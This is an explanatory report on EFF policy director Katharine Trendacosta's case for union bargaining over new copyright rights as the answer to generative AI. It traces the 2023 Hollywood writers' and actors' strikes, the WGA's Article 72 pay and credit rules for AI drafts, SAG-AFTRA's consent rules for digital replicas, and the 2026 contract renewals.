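# Katharine Trendacosta on the 2023 Hollywood Strikes and AI

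## Trendacosta's case for labor contracts over new copyright

Katharine Trendacosta is Director of Policy and Advocacy at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, where she coordinates federal activism. She was a writer and editor for many years at io9, a website about science fiction and science, and has a law degree from the University of Southern California. According to her EFF staff biography, *Katharine Trendacosta*, working in media led her to law school to learn more about copyright and fair use, the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

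In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike, partly over generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, images, sound or video. Creative workers who feared the technology could bargain as employees for limits on how studios use it, or they could seek a new right under copyright law that would let owners refuse AI training or charge for it. EFF favored bargaining and opposed the new right. Trendacosta set out much of the reasoning in her signed essays, chiefly by arguing that stronger copyright tends to reward the companies that hold it and does little for the artists who made the work.

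### The strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) is a pair of allied unions, East and West, for US film and television writers. It negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. The writers struck for 148 days, from May 2 to September 27, 2023, according to JIPEL, a New York University law journal. SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors, broadcasters and other performers, struck the same employers on July 14, beginning the first joint strike since 1960, according to TechYes. The actors' strike ended on November 9, after 118 days, and SAG-AFTRA's members ratified their new contract on December 5.

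As the talks went on, AI grew from a demand that had looked minor into the one that resonated most, according to Fortune (2023). Brookings, a Washington research institute, reported that this change happened within months, and followed a writer named Tolli who came to fear that studios would replace writers and destroy the career ladder he was climbing. Los Angeles Times' *Your boss wants AI to replace you* (2023) described a subtler worry, that studios would keep writers but downgrade them to reworking software-written scripts. Actors, including background actors, also feared replacement.

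Still, neither strike was only about AI. Dalton (2023), in *Writers strike*, called the technology a wild card alongside more traditional disputes over pay, benefits and job protections. MacKaron (2023), in *Union Negotiations and Generative AI*, a handout for New Mexico legislators, listed four issues behind the actors' strike and put pay and residuals (payments for the reuse of a film or show) ahead of AI. According to the handout, the studios' offer would have left performers earning less, after inflation, than they had in 2020, and that loss would have lasted through 2026.

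When the writers raised AI, the studios first offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. Fortune reported that the studios thought it too early to settle terms and preferred to return to the subject in 2026. The dispute with the actors was sharper. As the actors' strike began, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, said the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and own the scans permanently. The AMPTP denied this and said its proposal limited the use of each scan to the production that had hired the actor.

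### What a union contract does that copyright does not

A collective bargaining agreement is a contract between a union and employers that sets minimum terms for everyone working under it. The WGA's three-year contract with all the major studios, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), sets minimum pay for about 11,500 writers, by Brookings's count. A writer with a strong agent can negotiate more, but even a newcomer who would sign almost anything for a first job cannot agree to less, because US labor law does not let an employer use a private deal with one worker to undercut the union contract.

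Copyright offers screenwriters no such floor, since they usually do not own what they write. In *AI and Copyright*, the screenwriter John August (2023) described speaking for the WGA West at a US Copyright Office session that May, where he said that guild writers create works made for hire. The copyright in such a work belongs from the start to the employer or commissioning company, not to the person who made it.

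When a staff writer on a television drama writes an episode, the studio owns the script from the moment she writes it. If Congress required AI companies to obtain a training license (permission, usually for a fee, to train a model on copyrighted works), they would ask the studio for it and pay the studio. The writer would receive money only if a contract gave her a share. The studio could also train its own model on ten seasons of scripts without anyone's permission, because it already holds the rights.

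Labor contracts are clearly the better remedy for Hollywood's writers, even before considering AI, because a new right for copyright owners would go to the writers' employers. The argument is harder to make for artists who own their copyrights, such as freelance illustrators and photographers, but EFF's case has to hold for them too.

### Trendacosta on who gains from stronger copyright

Trendacosta made a version of this argument before generative AI became an issue. In *Why Companies Keep Folding to Copyright Pressure, Even If They Shouldn't* (August 2021), she objected to a campaign by record labels, with help from members of Congress, to make Twitter pay for music licenses. She wrote that artists deserve to be paid, but that the labels' complaints had less to do with individual artists' pay than with the labels' own control.

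Trendacosta's main example was Content ID, YouTube's automated filter, which compares each upload with a database of copyrighted material. When the filter finds a match, even of a few seconds, the rightsholder can block the video or take its advertising revenue. She reported that 90 percent of the rightsholders using Content ID choose to take the money automatically, and that creators dispute fewer than one percent of matches. She also cited an estimate by WatchMojo, one of the largest YouTube channels, that about two billion dollars had gone to rightsholders instead of creators over six years.

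Those figures are suggestive, but WatchMojo makes its money on YouTube and has a stake in the answer. The low rate of disputes could mean that most matches are correct. Trendacosta read it as a sign of creators' weakness, because a creator who disputes a claim gives up revenue in the meantime and risks losing the channel. Her reading is plausible, and it describes the problem that matters for AI, where a creator has a legal right (here, fair use) but cannot risk exercising it against a much larger company.

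Trendacosta mentioned the strikes in her April 2024 essay *The Motion Picture Association Doesn't Get To Decide Who The First Amendment Protects*. The Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for six large film and television studios, had asked Congress for a law letting courts order internet providers to block whole websites for copyright infringement. Trendacosta answered that such a law would not help artists. She said they had made very clear that they wanted audiences to see their work, which studios were locking away for a tax write-off; more small and midsize films; and "a fair deal, not nearly five months of strikes". That length fits the writers' strike, which lasted 148 days. She also accused the association of having just tried to push its own artists into the gig economy.

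She was writing about site-blocking there and did not mention AI. But the passage shows that she understood the artists to be asking for better terms of employment, while studios asked for stronger copyright in the artists' name. Her most direct objection to a new property right in response to AI came in July 2025, in *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed – And It's So Much Worse*, where she said that a proposed federal right over digital likenesses would consolidate control over their commercial use and do nothing to prevent it. None of these essays proposes a union contract as the remedy for AI, so her preference for bargaining has to be inferred. EFF stated that position explicitly.

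### The training right that artists would sign away

EFF published *AI Art Generators and the Online Image Market*, a post mostly about pictures, in spring 2023 while the WGA was still negotiating. EFF granted that artists have good reason to worry, because a replacement that an employer can own outright, or that costs less than a worker, can leave fewer people with jobs. It then asked readers to imagine a law that bans training a model on copyrighted work without permission.

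EFF conceded that the law would at first work as its supporters hope, making AI tools disappear or get worse and so reducing the pressure on wages. Over the longer run, it expected the reverse. A small number of companies commission millions of works a year under standard contracts that no individual artist can negotiate. Once a training right existed, these companies would add a clause transferring it to themselves. They could then lawfully train on large collections of work that few others could match, and use the resulting models to replace the artists who had signed. Hobbyists and small competitors would have no AI tools at all.

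EFF wrote that video game companies were already requiring voice actors to begin each recording session by waiving, on tape, any right to control whether a model trains on their voices. This is the best evidence in the post, since it shows companies demanding the waiver before any statute had created the right, though EFF did not say how many companies did it. Its other main example, about the picture agency Getty Images, is a prediction. Getty was suing over AI training at the time, and EFF pointed out that fees to creative workers are Getty's largest single expense. Getty therefore had an obvious motive to gather training rights from its photographers and then stop paying them.

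EFF's second objection to a training right concerns speech more than wages. In the companion post *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art*, published April 3, Kit Walsh (2023) argued that the same rules let artists borrow from colleagues and from media they admire and protect image generators. If courts or legislators narrowed those rules to stop the generators, artists would also have less freedom to borrow.

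Others also favored a labor approach over new copyright, for their own reasons. Cory Doctorow, a novelist who also works with EFF, is on balance against AI art, but in *Rewriting copyright law to combat AI won't protect creators* he argues that training a model on scraped work does not infringe copyright, and he looks to labor law for the remedy. A passage on the technology writer Molly White's website argues that telling creative workers to rely on more copyright treats them as small businesses negotiating with other businesses, when they are workers who stand to gain from allying with other workers. The Taper, a University of Virginia library blog, argued in *Publishers Weekly* (August 2023) that copyright cannot save the parts of the creative economy that AI could wreck soonest, and pointed to the two strikes as the better model.

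The argument depends on artists being able to sign away the new right. But US copyright law already lets authors cancel a transfer of their copyright after 35 years, and no contract can remove that power. A legislature could in principle design a training right the same way, or have it pay creators through a collective fund regardless of their contracts. EFF's post does not discuss such a design. The objection is a strong one for illustrators and novelists, but such a right would probably do little for screenwriters, because the 35-year rule excludes works made for hire and a training right based on copyright ownership would have the same gap.

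### How much power the studios have

The whole bargaining-power argument depends on there being few buyers. Trendacosta addressed this in *The Best Big Media Merger Is No Merger At All* (December 2025), when Netflix and Paramount Skydance were competing to take over Warner Bros. Discovery. She opposed both bids, writing that Hollywood already had too few players and that a working antitrust regime would stop the sale and the hostile takeover.

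Trendacosta discussed labor only briefly in the essay. She listed "the labor issues" among the reasons to oppose mergers, but wrote mainly about the price and quality of streaming and the disappearance of copies that viewers can own. She also wrote that studios have chosen to consolidate instead of making new exclusive shows, because new shows require taking risks and paying creative people. This comes close to a point EFF needs, that a writer with fewer studios to sell to has less room to refuse a contract clause. Trendacosta did not make that point in the essay, and she offered no figures on pay or employment.

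Consolidation also poses a problem for the argument for labor contracts, because a handful of companies that can dictate terms to individuals might be able to dictate them to a union too. But a union can strike. A publisher loses almost nothing when one illustrator refuses a contract, whereas writers and actors brought Hollywood production to a halt when they stopped work together.

### Why EFF thought bargaining suited the problem

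In a 2023 post, EFF praised the WGA's opening proposal on AI as labor strategy but criticized the guild's grasp of the technology. The guild claimed that a model assembles a mosaic from its training data, which EFF said was less true than the guild suggested. The proposal did not depend on that claim. Writers could use AI output as research material, much as they might use a Wikipedia article, but it could not count as source material for an adaptation or replace a human writer. A studio making anything under the guild's Minimum Basic Agreement would still have to hire a person and pay at least the guild's rate.

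EFF most liked a proposal it called a "poison pill". The guild held that AI output cannot have an author or a copyright. A studio that filmed an AI-written script would therefore save the writer's fee but lose control of the film's underlying text, a bad trade for a company whose business depends on owning rights. The proposal that EFF preferred to new copyright thus relied partly on an existing limit in copyright law.

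Critics pointed to that overlap. Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) backed the strike but rejected the AI demands, partly on the ground that copyright law already discouraged studios from replacing writers with AI, since no studio would put millions of dollars into a script it could not protect. But studios can also combine human and AI writing. Copyright covers the human contribution to a mixed work, so a studio could generate a draft, pay a writer a smaller fee to rework it, and own a good deal of the result. Writers feared this downgrading in May 2023, and only a rule about pay and credit can address it.

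The guild also wanted something closer to the remedy EFF opposed. According to MacKaron's handout, the WGA asked for a ban on training studios' AI programs on its members' work, and might have accepted a license fee instead. This amounts to a training right, but the union would hold it and could use its contract to keep studios from making each new hire sign it away.

*Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, treats the writers' strike as a case of creators handling AI through private negotiation. The greatest weakness of the bargaining approach is that most of the artists in EFF's own examples have no such negotiation to join. Illustrators and photographers often freelance, and federal labor law gives the right to bargain collectively to employees, not independent contractors. This is presumably why Doctorow asks for a new labor law.

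The writers' own union did not treat the contract as enough either. Just after the writers' strike ended, while the actors were still on strike, August said in a further statement for the WGA West that the guild had won groundbreaking protections but needed public policy as well. He repeated, though, that its members do not hold the copyright in their scripts.

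## The writers' contract: AI, credit and pay

The protections that August called groundbreaking are all in Article 72 of the Minimum Basic Agreement, which the guild and the studios added in September 2023. Most of the article concerns money and credit. Studios may still use generative AI, but the article removes most of the savings from generating a draft and paying a writer the lower rewrite rate to fix it.

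### The clauses of Article 72

The memorandum of agreement published by the WGA (2023) sets out the article in clauses A to G. Clause A defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them, and its examples include ChatGPT and Midjourney. The definition excludes the older software used for visual effects.

The rest depends on clause B. AI is not a person, so it cannot be a "writer" under the contract, and nothing it produces can be "literary material". Literary material is the MBA's term for the scripts, treatments and other writing on which a writer's pay and credit depend. A studio therefore cannot treat a chatbot as the first writer on a project and the human as the second.

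Clause C applies when a company gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells her to base a script on it. The company must tell her that AI produced the text. It cannot count the text as assigned material (existing writing that a studio hands over, which lowers the fee) or as source material (an earlier work, such as a novel, which can reduce her credit). One defender of the deal, quoted in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, said that AI output "does not stand on its own" the way a book being adapted does. The company also cannot use the AI text to deny the writer separated rights, which are rights and payments, including some for sequels, that the MBA gives to writers of original material even though the studio owns the copyright.

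Clause C requires the company to disclose AI text that it wants the writer to build on. The WGA's guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the duty more broadly, as covering any material that AI generated or that incorporates AI output. A studio might therefore dispute whether it had to disclose AI-written notes on a writer's second draft.

Under clauses D and E, a writer needs the company's consent to use AI and must follow its policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright. If it agrees, what she writes with AI still counts as literary material. The company cannot require her to write with ChatGPT or a similar program as a condition of employment, though it can require software that generates no text, such as a plagiarism checker. She cannot stop the company from generating a draft with AI before it hires her.

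Clause F reserves both sides' legal positions on AI training. Under clause G, if the guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how the company uses and plans to use AI. Confidentiality agreements cover the meetings.

### What a studio owes for work on an AI draft

In an example in Article 72, a studio generates a complete screenplay with AI, gives a writer only that screenplay, and tells her to rewrite it. The studio must pay her the minimum for a screenplay plus the supplement due when a writer starts without assigned material.

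For a feature with a budget of $5 million or more, the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) lists those payments as $103,822 and $23,077 until May 2027. The AMPTP (2026) also lists the first figure, under the contract clause cited in the example. The two payments total $126,899, which is the guild's minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment. If a human had written the first draft, the studio would owe only the rewrite minimum of $46,152.

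| Job on a feature film, May 2026 to May 2027 | Budget of $5 million or more | Budget under $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an AI-generated screenplay | $126,899 | $61,990 |
| Rewriting another writer's screenplay | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| "Page-one rewrite" of another writer's screenplay | $57,500 | $31,500 |

The page-one rate, new in 2026, applies when a contract expressly hires a writer to replace all or nearly all of an existing script. A studio could not use it for an AI draft, because the rate covers only work on an assigned screenplay and AI text does not count as a screenplay.

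Part of this difference arises because the larger fee covers two drafts and the rewrite fee covers one. But the schedule's fee for the first draft alone is $92,305, still twice the rewrite fee.

The writer is also treated as the first writer when the credits are decided, so her script counts even if the studio later hires someone else to rewrite it. The second writer is due the ordinary rewrite minimum. The credited writers of a feature later receive 1.2 percent of the distributor's gross receipts from most television and streaming reuse.

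In television, too, a studio that supplies an AI-generated story for an hour of network prime time must pay the minimum for a story and a teleplay, $47,460, instead of $31,225 for the teleplay alone. Until the 2026 contract, a television writer working from source material typically received a "Teleplay by" credit and about two-thirds of the full residual. The WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* puts the difference at $10,297 for an hour-long episode in its first year on the largest streaming services. Without clause C, which keeps AI text from counting as source material, a studio might have claimed that discount by starting from an AI story. The 2026 contract ended the discount for episodes with no separate story credit, whatever the source.

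This largely addresses writers' fear of being downgraded to repairing AI drafts. It helps established writers less, because the figures are minimums. A studio that normally pays a writer $500,000 for an original screenplay could probably offer her $200,000 to fix an AI draft and still comply.

### What studios can still do

Studios can still generate as many outlines and scripts with AI as they like. Article 72 governs what a company owes the writers it hires, but does not itself require it to hire any. Other parts of the contract do require hiring in television. A bargaining chart that the WGA (2023) issued on September 25 shows that most series in production must employ between three and six writers, depending on the length of the season, unless one person writes every episode. For feature films, the main deterrent to shooting an unedited AI script is still that the studio cannot own the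 text.

Clause C also has an exception for AI text that someone has already published or exploited. A studio might use this exception by putting an AI story online and then hiring a writer to adapt it as if it were a novel. The contract bars companies from publishing AI text to evade the rule, though the guild would have to show that this was the purpose. The ban would not cover an AI-written novel that a studio bought after an outsider published it.

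By September 2023 the guild had won its demand that AI output not count as source material, with the exception for published text, and clause B's rule that AI output is not literary material. The larger gap is over training AI on members' work. The guild had also demanded a ban on this, but its chart shows none.

Clause F instead leaves each side free to make its legal arguments. It gives the example of a writer claiming that the rights they reserved in a script cover training a model. The studios also reserve their arguments, and they usually hold the copyright. *Hollywood screenwriters' deal hints at future labor battles* (Coyle, 2023) correctly reported that nothing in the deal prohibits studios from training AI on scripts they own.

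Sympathetic commentators have sometimes claimed that the writers won more than they did. Salvaggio (2023), in *What the WGA Contract Tells Us About Workers Navigating AI*, wrote that writers had asserted authority over how and when their writing trains generative models. *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, credits writers with a term against training on their work without consent, but Clause F contains no such term.

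### Whether the clauses protected anyone

Barry Diller, chairman of the digital media company IAC, told CNBC that the writers had spent months bargaining over AI and ended up with "a paragraph that protected nothing from no one". He was close to right about training but wrong about pay, because a writer on minimum terms can now demand more than twice the rewrite fee when AI generated the draft. In Coyle's article, Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology at Babson College, hoped that other creative industries would copy the deal because it more or less ensured that humans would work alongside AI. That is somewhat too generous, since the contract's AI article never obliges a studio to hire anyone.

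Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, made the opposite objection, writing that banning tools that make organizations more productive condemns the economy to stagnation. But the contract bans very little. It lets writers use AI with consent, and lets studios use it if they pay the full minimum to the writer who takes over the draft.

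Salvaggio's essay counters Atkinson's argument, though it was not written in response to him. In his view, the terms let skilled workers decide which parts of their work to automate, and the efficiencies they find can benefit the company too. He also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning about "so-so technologies", which displace workers without any real gain in productivity. Salvaggio expected this to happen with scripts, with studios losing writers in exchange for cheap, bad ideas. He based that judgment on the models of 2023, which he thought could not reliably produce original plots or surprising characters. It has held up less well than his point about letting workers decide what to automate.

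Atkinson's objection still has some force. If an AI draft did save a writer two months, clause C would make the studio pay as though it had not, so the studio would have less reason to use one. But a writer who uses AI with permission keeps the whole fee for faster work. The contract mainly changes who gets the savings. It could also slow adoption, because a studio that gains nothing from a writer's use of AI may see little reason to consent.

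The chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind* tries to explain how writers who own no copyright got even this much. An artist is in a "double bind" when she wants to use AI but also fears that it will replace her. Courts are unlikely to resolve this for her, because the parties to the big lawsuits are companies. If the New York Times won its case against Microsoft and OpenAI over AI training, for example, its journalists' contracts would not change. While the law was unclear, the screenwriters could negotiate their own line between AI that helps them and AI that replaces them.

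The writers also had leverage because a studio needs human writing to own a script. The chapter compares this with choreography, where copyright protects little and established artists use licenses and trusts to control how companies restage their dances. The comparison is helpful, but a choreographer usually needs a reputation before anyone will accept her terms, while the MBA covers even a writer on her first job.

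The chapter warns that writers could become redundant if the requirement for a human author faded. The pay rules in Article 72 would still apply until the contract expired, but the guild would have much less leverage in the next negotiation.

### Evidence on enforcement

By 2025 the guild had met individually with every major studio about AI. Written By, the WGA West's magazine, reported that it had so far seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work with such material.

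That is good news for writers, but only weak evidence that the clauses work. The studios may have held back because of the pay rules, or because they worried about copyright or found the drafts poor. The guild also depends heavily on what companies tell it in confidential meetings and on what writers notice, and a writer who receives an undisclosed AI draft may have no way of knowing.

To learn more about AI use, the WGA West's board appointed an AI Advisory Committee, led by the writers John Rogers and Deric Hughes, to gather members' experiences. The union also asks any writer who encounters AI on a covered job to report it. Clause G preserves the guild's right under federal labor law to seek the information it needs to enforce Article 72. If a studio underpaid a writer for work on an AI draft, the writer could also take the claim to arbitration through the guild.

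Neither the Written By article nor the guild's online guide, updated on November 13, 2026, mentions a grievance or an arbitration over AI. Unions often settle claims privately, so this is weak evidence that there were none. Neither source therefore reports a ruling on the hard cases, such as an AI draft that a producer has partly rewritten before the writer sees it.

The negotiators also did not have some uses of AI in mind in 2023. The guild now tells writers to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, including those on Zoom, because a transcript gives the company written material it has not paid for. That advice comes from the union's long campaign against unpaid writing and does not depend on Article 72.

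### The 2026 renewal

The two sides negotiated the next contract without a strike. They reached a tentative agreement in early April 2026, after roughly three weeks of talks, and Fortune (2026) called the deal a surprise. On April 24 the WGA (2026) announced that members had ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456.

The new contract keeps all the 2023 AI terms and adds one. Under the WGA's (2026) memorandum of agreement, a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses literary material to an outside firm, for payment, to train a commercial AI system that is open to the public and creates new outputs. If the guild asks, the company must meet to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any".

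Suppose a studio sells an AI company the right to train a public chatbot on 2,000 of its scripts. The studio must tell the guild and, on request, meet to discuss the deal, again under confidentiality agreements. It can then keep all the money. The wording of the new clause does not require the writers' consent or notice to the guild before the studio signs.

The duty to notify is also easy to avoid. It does not apply when a studio trains its own model, licenses scripts to an affiliated company, takes no payment, or supplies a system that the public cannot use. It may not cover finished films and shows either. The WGA summary of the deal applies the duty to productions based on members' scripts, but the contract clause mentions only literary material, and the summary states that the contract's wording prevails.

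Notice still has some value, because a union that knows who bought the scripts, and perhaps for how much, is better placed to bring the claims that clause F reserves and to propose a price in the next talks. In *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, describes the writers' AI terms as focused on transparency and tells employers to expect further demands for compensation. The firm says the Directors Guild of America also won transparency over training licenses in 2026, along with an employer-funded program to help directors adapt to AI.

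The memorandum labels the writers' clause as the outcome of the guild's Proposal No. 39 but does not record what the guild first asked for. The guild publicly demanded a training ban in 2023 and still does not have one. It has also not won a guaranteed share of license fees.

Part of the reason may be that the WGA had a more urgent problem. The cost of its main health plan had risen by 13 percent a year since 2019, while a shrinking industry offered fewer jobs. The WGA projected that the new contract would bring the health fund at least $321 million in additional contributions, $280 million of it new money from the companies. To get that, its negotiators accepted a four-year term instead of the usual three. This is a drawback of handling AI through a union contract, since the union also needs concessions from the studios on health insurance and wages.

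The longer term also delays the next full negotiation over AI until 2030. The twice-yearly meetings continue, but companies do not have to agree to anything at them. The writers went on strike five months after ChatGPT was released, and more than seven years will have passed since its release when their current contract expires.

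## The actors' contract: consent and pay for digital copies

Article 72 deals with software-generated text. The actors wanted protection from AI replacements too, but their strike began with a dispute over copying real people.

### The dispute over scanning background actors

The union gave two figures for what the studios offered to pay to scan background actors, who have no lines and fill out a scene. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland said it was one day's pay at the press conference that opened the strike, as quoted in GamesRadar's *SAG claims studios wanted to scan background actors and own their likeness*. SAG-AFTRA's *An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update* put it at half a day's pay. At the union rate of $187 a day reported in Videomaker's *Background actors worry studios will replace them with body scans*, half a day's pay would have been less than $100 for a permanent copy. The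 union also said the studios wanted to create new scenes with principal performers (those with speaking parts) without informed consent, and to train AI on performances without consent or pay.

In the AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023), the studios denied the claim about background actors and added that any use outside the film the actor was hired for would require the actor's consent and a negotiated fee, subject to a minimum. They were describing their "current" proposal, so the union may have meant an earlier draft.

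Even by the AMPTP's account, background actors had reason to worry. A studio could have hired them for a day, scanned them, and used the copies in a month of crowd scenes for the same film. The AMPTP did not mention any further pay for that.

Studios were already scanning performers. A background actor named Rubalcaba said she posed for a rig of cameras in a trailer, and Videomaker reported that nobody told her what the scans were for. Another, Kreuzer, told Capital & Main that she felt pressured to agree to a scan. The production had asked whether she was free for weeks of shooting but never called her again. Her story shows why a rule limited to future films would not have been enough, though it doesn't prove that a replica took her place.

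### Replicas and synthetic performers in the 2023 contract

The contract that ended the strike defines three kinds of digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. It separately covers synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that look human but don't resemble any recognizable actor. The table follows SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members.

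| Category | How a producer makes it | Consent | Minimum pay for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment-based replica | With the performer's participation, such as a scan, during a job | The performer's | In the same film, pay for the days she would have worked; in another film, a negotiated fee with the day-performer rate as the floor |
| Independently created replica | Without her participation, for a film she does not work on | The performer's | None; the parties negotiate |
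| Background actor replica | With the actor's participation, during a background job | The actor's | In the same film, nothing beyond pay for the scan; in another film, a negotiated fee with the background daily rate as the floor |
| Synthetic performer | With generative AI, and without a human voice | No individual's, unless the producer borrows an actor's features | None; the producer must notify the union and bargain |

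For all three kinds of replica, a producer seeking consent must give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. If the replica is made as part of a job, the consent must also stand out in the contract, and the performer must sign or initial it separately. The producer must notify her 48 hours before a scan, or when she is hired if that is later, and the time she spends being scanned counts as work.

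When hiring an actor, a producer cannot ask her to approve every future use of her replica. The producer has to seek consent for another project when it comes up. A narrow exception covers linked projects such as a trilogy, if the producer names each film, describes the use in reasonable detail, and employs the actor on all of them.

This rule addresses much of EFF's objection to a training right, which was that artists would have to sign it away to get work. The studio still owns the replica, but SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, written to answer members' objections, describes the consent requirement as an exception to the employer's rights under copyright law. An actor who owns no copyright can therefore still stop the studio from using her replica in another film.

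Consent does not automatically end when a performer dies. If the performer never gave consent, the producer must ask the estate or whoever controls the performer's likeness, and can ask the union instead if it cannot find that person. Some members asked why the union should have this power. SAG-AFTRA replied that the law gives a dead performer's likeness very little protection, especially in films, and that the union would first make sure the producer had tried every reasonable way to find a representative.

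The exceptions to the consent requirement are fairly wide. Producers can adjust a performance without consent for timing, pitch, wardrobe, ratings and similar purposes, and the 2023 terms also let them use a replica to dub an actor into another language. They also don't need consent for an independently created replica if the First Amendment would protect the use, for example in satire, a docudrama or a biographical film. So a studio making a drama about a famous actor's life might be able to recreate him without his consent.

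The contract addressed a problem for background actors that the AMPTP's statement had left open. A producer cannot use a replica to avoid hiring someone it would otherwise have hired. Replicas also cannot fill the places the contract reserves for human background actors, though it reserves only a set number per production. If a studio uses a background actor's replica in a speaking role, it must pay the actor as a principal for the days the role would have taken.

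The terms for synthetic performers are much weaker. Producers acknowledged "the importance of human performance" and agreed to notify the union and bargain over what they would give in return for using synthetic performers, which could include money. They need an individual actor's consent only if they prompt the AI with her name or facial features and the result has recognizable eyes, ears, nose or mouth. Asking for one actor's eyes and another's nose would require consent from both.

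### When a studio wants the replica in more scenes

Suppose that in early 2024 a studio hired an actor for five days on a thriller at $1,500 a day and scanned her on the third day. The union minimum for a day performer, an actor with lines who works by the day, was then $1,158. She would have earned nothing extra for the scan, because the studio was already paying for her time. If she had come in only for the scan, she would have earned a full day's pay.

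The consent she signed described one use of the replica, a scene in which her character falls from a roof. During editing, the studio decides to add a phone call she never filmed.

The studio can create the fall digitally without asking her again. It needs new consent for the call because the description she signed did not cover it. She can refuse. If she agrees, the producer must estimate in good faith how many days she would have worked on the two scenes. If the estimate is one day for each scene, she is due $3,000, because the contract uses the higher of her own daily rate and the minimum. At the minimum rate, she would be due $2,316. If the scenes stay in the film, she also earns residuals as if she had played them herself.

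An actor gets no extra pay for her digital replica's work if her original fee already covered that much work. SAG-AFTRA gives the example of an actor with a major role in an hour-long television episode who works three days in person while her replica does the equivalent of three more. Film actors paid a large flat fee under the contract's Schedule F also get nothing extra for a replica's work in the same film.

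A sequel would need new consent, and the $1,158 day rate would be only the minimum when she negotiated the fee. She would have much more bargaining power than when she was first hired, since the studio would want something that only she could approve.

### The objections before ratification

Members saw that this protection was weakest when actors were being hired. They asked whether a producer could turn away an actor who refused a scan, and SAG-AFTRA answered, "The short answer is yes." The union argued that producers had always been able to do this, but less openly, and that actors would now know in advance and could decide whether they wanted the job.

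That answer was candid, but notice helps most when an actor can turn down the job. For someone living on background work, consenting to a first scan may differ little from signing the waivers that EFF said video game companies were demanding from voice actors. The contract protects her better after the scan, because it limits what she can sign away and bars the studio from using the scan to replace her on the same film.

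Members also worried that the phrase "reasonably specific" would let producers give vague descriptions. The union was confident that an arbitrator would require specific ones, though it had no ruling under the new terms to cite.

Screen Daily reported that the actor and filmmaker Justine Bateman attacked the deal for accepting synthetic performers and digital doubles in place of human performances. Matthew Modine, who had run against the union's president, Fran Drescher, also urged a "no" vote. According to Fortune (2023), he said he could not endorse a contract that compromised performers' independence and financial futures. During the talks, Drescher had called informed consent and compensation for AI copies a "deal breaker." Truthdig's *SAG-AFTRA's New Contract Falls Short on AI* raised the fear that generative AI could upend whole fields, such as voice acting, animation and stunt work.

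SAG-AFTRA said it had never aimed to ban AI. Under federal labor law, employers must bargain over some subjects but may decline to discuss others, and the union thought AI raised issues of both kinds. This distinction limits what a union can insist on, but the union can still ask for more. SAG-AFTRA's better argument was that without the clause, studios could have used synthetic performers without telling anyone.

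Still, the union won only a right to bargain, which is weaker than a right to refuse. It had not settled who would receive the money if a studio paid to use a synthetic performer. It also failed to get a ban on AI training. It kept its legal arguments about training but, unlike the writers, did not get them written into the contract.

The World Socialist Web Site (2023), which urged members to reject the deal, complained that voting had begun before the union released the full text. The union's board had approved the agreement by 86 percent to 14, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023). DLA Piper (2023) reported that 78.33 percent of the members who voted were in favor. More than a fifth of voters therefore opposed the contract, after a strike of almost four months.

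### Tilly Norwood and the first years of the contract

The best-known dispute over synthetic performers was about Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actor" that did not come from a studio film. Many actors objected to Norwood in 2025, and some wanted pay for performers whose likenesses go into such characters, according to the Miami Herald's *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios*.

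The 2023 contract could do little about Norwood. It binds only the companies that sign it, so it would apply only if one of them cast her. Even then, the rule on facial features would help only an actor whose features the producer had deliberately requested and whose face was recognizable in the result. An actor whose performances were among thousands used for training would have no claim under that rule.

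When the union resumed negotiations in 2026, studio sources still described the use of synthetic performers as hypothetical, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. The major studios had therefore not seriously tested the weakest part of the contract. Their restraint is welcome, but hard to credit to a clause that required only notice and bargaining.

Many actors had already signed forms giving producers permission to use their "simulated likeness and voice". SAG-AFTRA considered that language void but admitted in its FAQs that it had no arbitration decision to confirm this. In *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, the union also acknowledged that the contract had no rules on storing replicas securely. It said it was relying on state law for the time being and would keep raising the matter with the AMPTP.

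### What changed for replicas in 2026

The two sides reached a new agreement on May 2, 2026, without a strike. Many of its AI terms fix problems in the 2023 agreement, so they are a good guide to where the union thought that agreement was weak. The details come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

The definition of an employment-based replica had become outdated. In 2023 studios usually made these replicas by scanning the actor, but they can now build them from the footage they shoot for the film. The new agreement gives these "no scan" replicas the same protections as scanned ones.

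Another change closes a gap in the rules on altering an actor's performance. Producers could do so without new consent if they stayed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". A studio might have rewritten the script after filming and then argued that the new lines were "scripted". Now a script counts only if the actor had received it by her last day on the scene.

Producers must now pay at least the day-performer rate for an independently created replica, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them. For films that begin shooting on or after July 1, 2027, producers will also need consent to dub with a replica.

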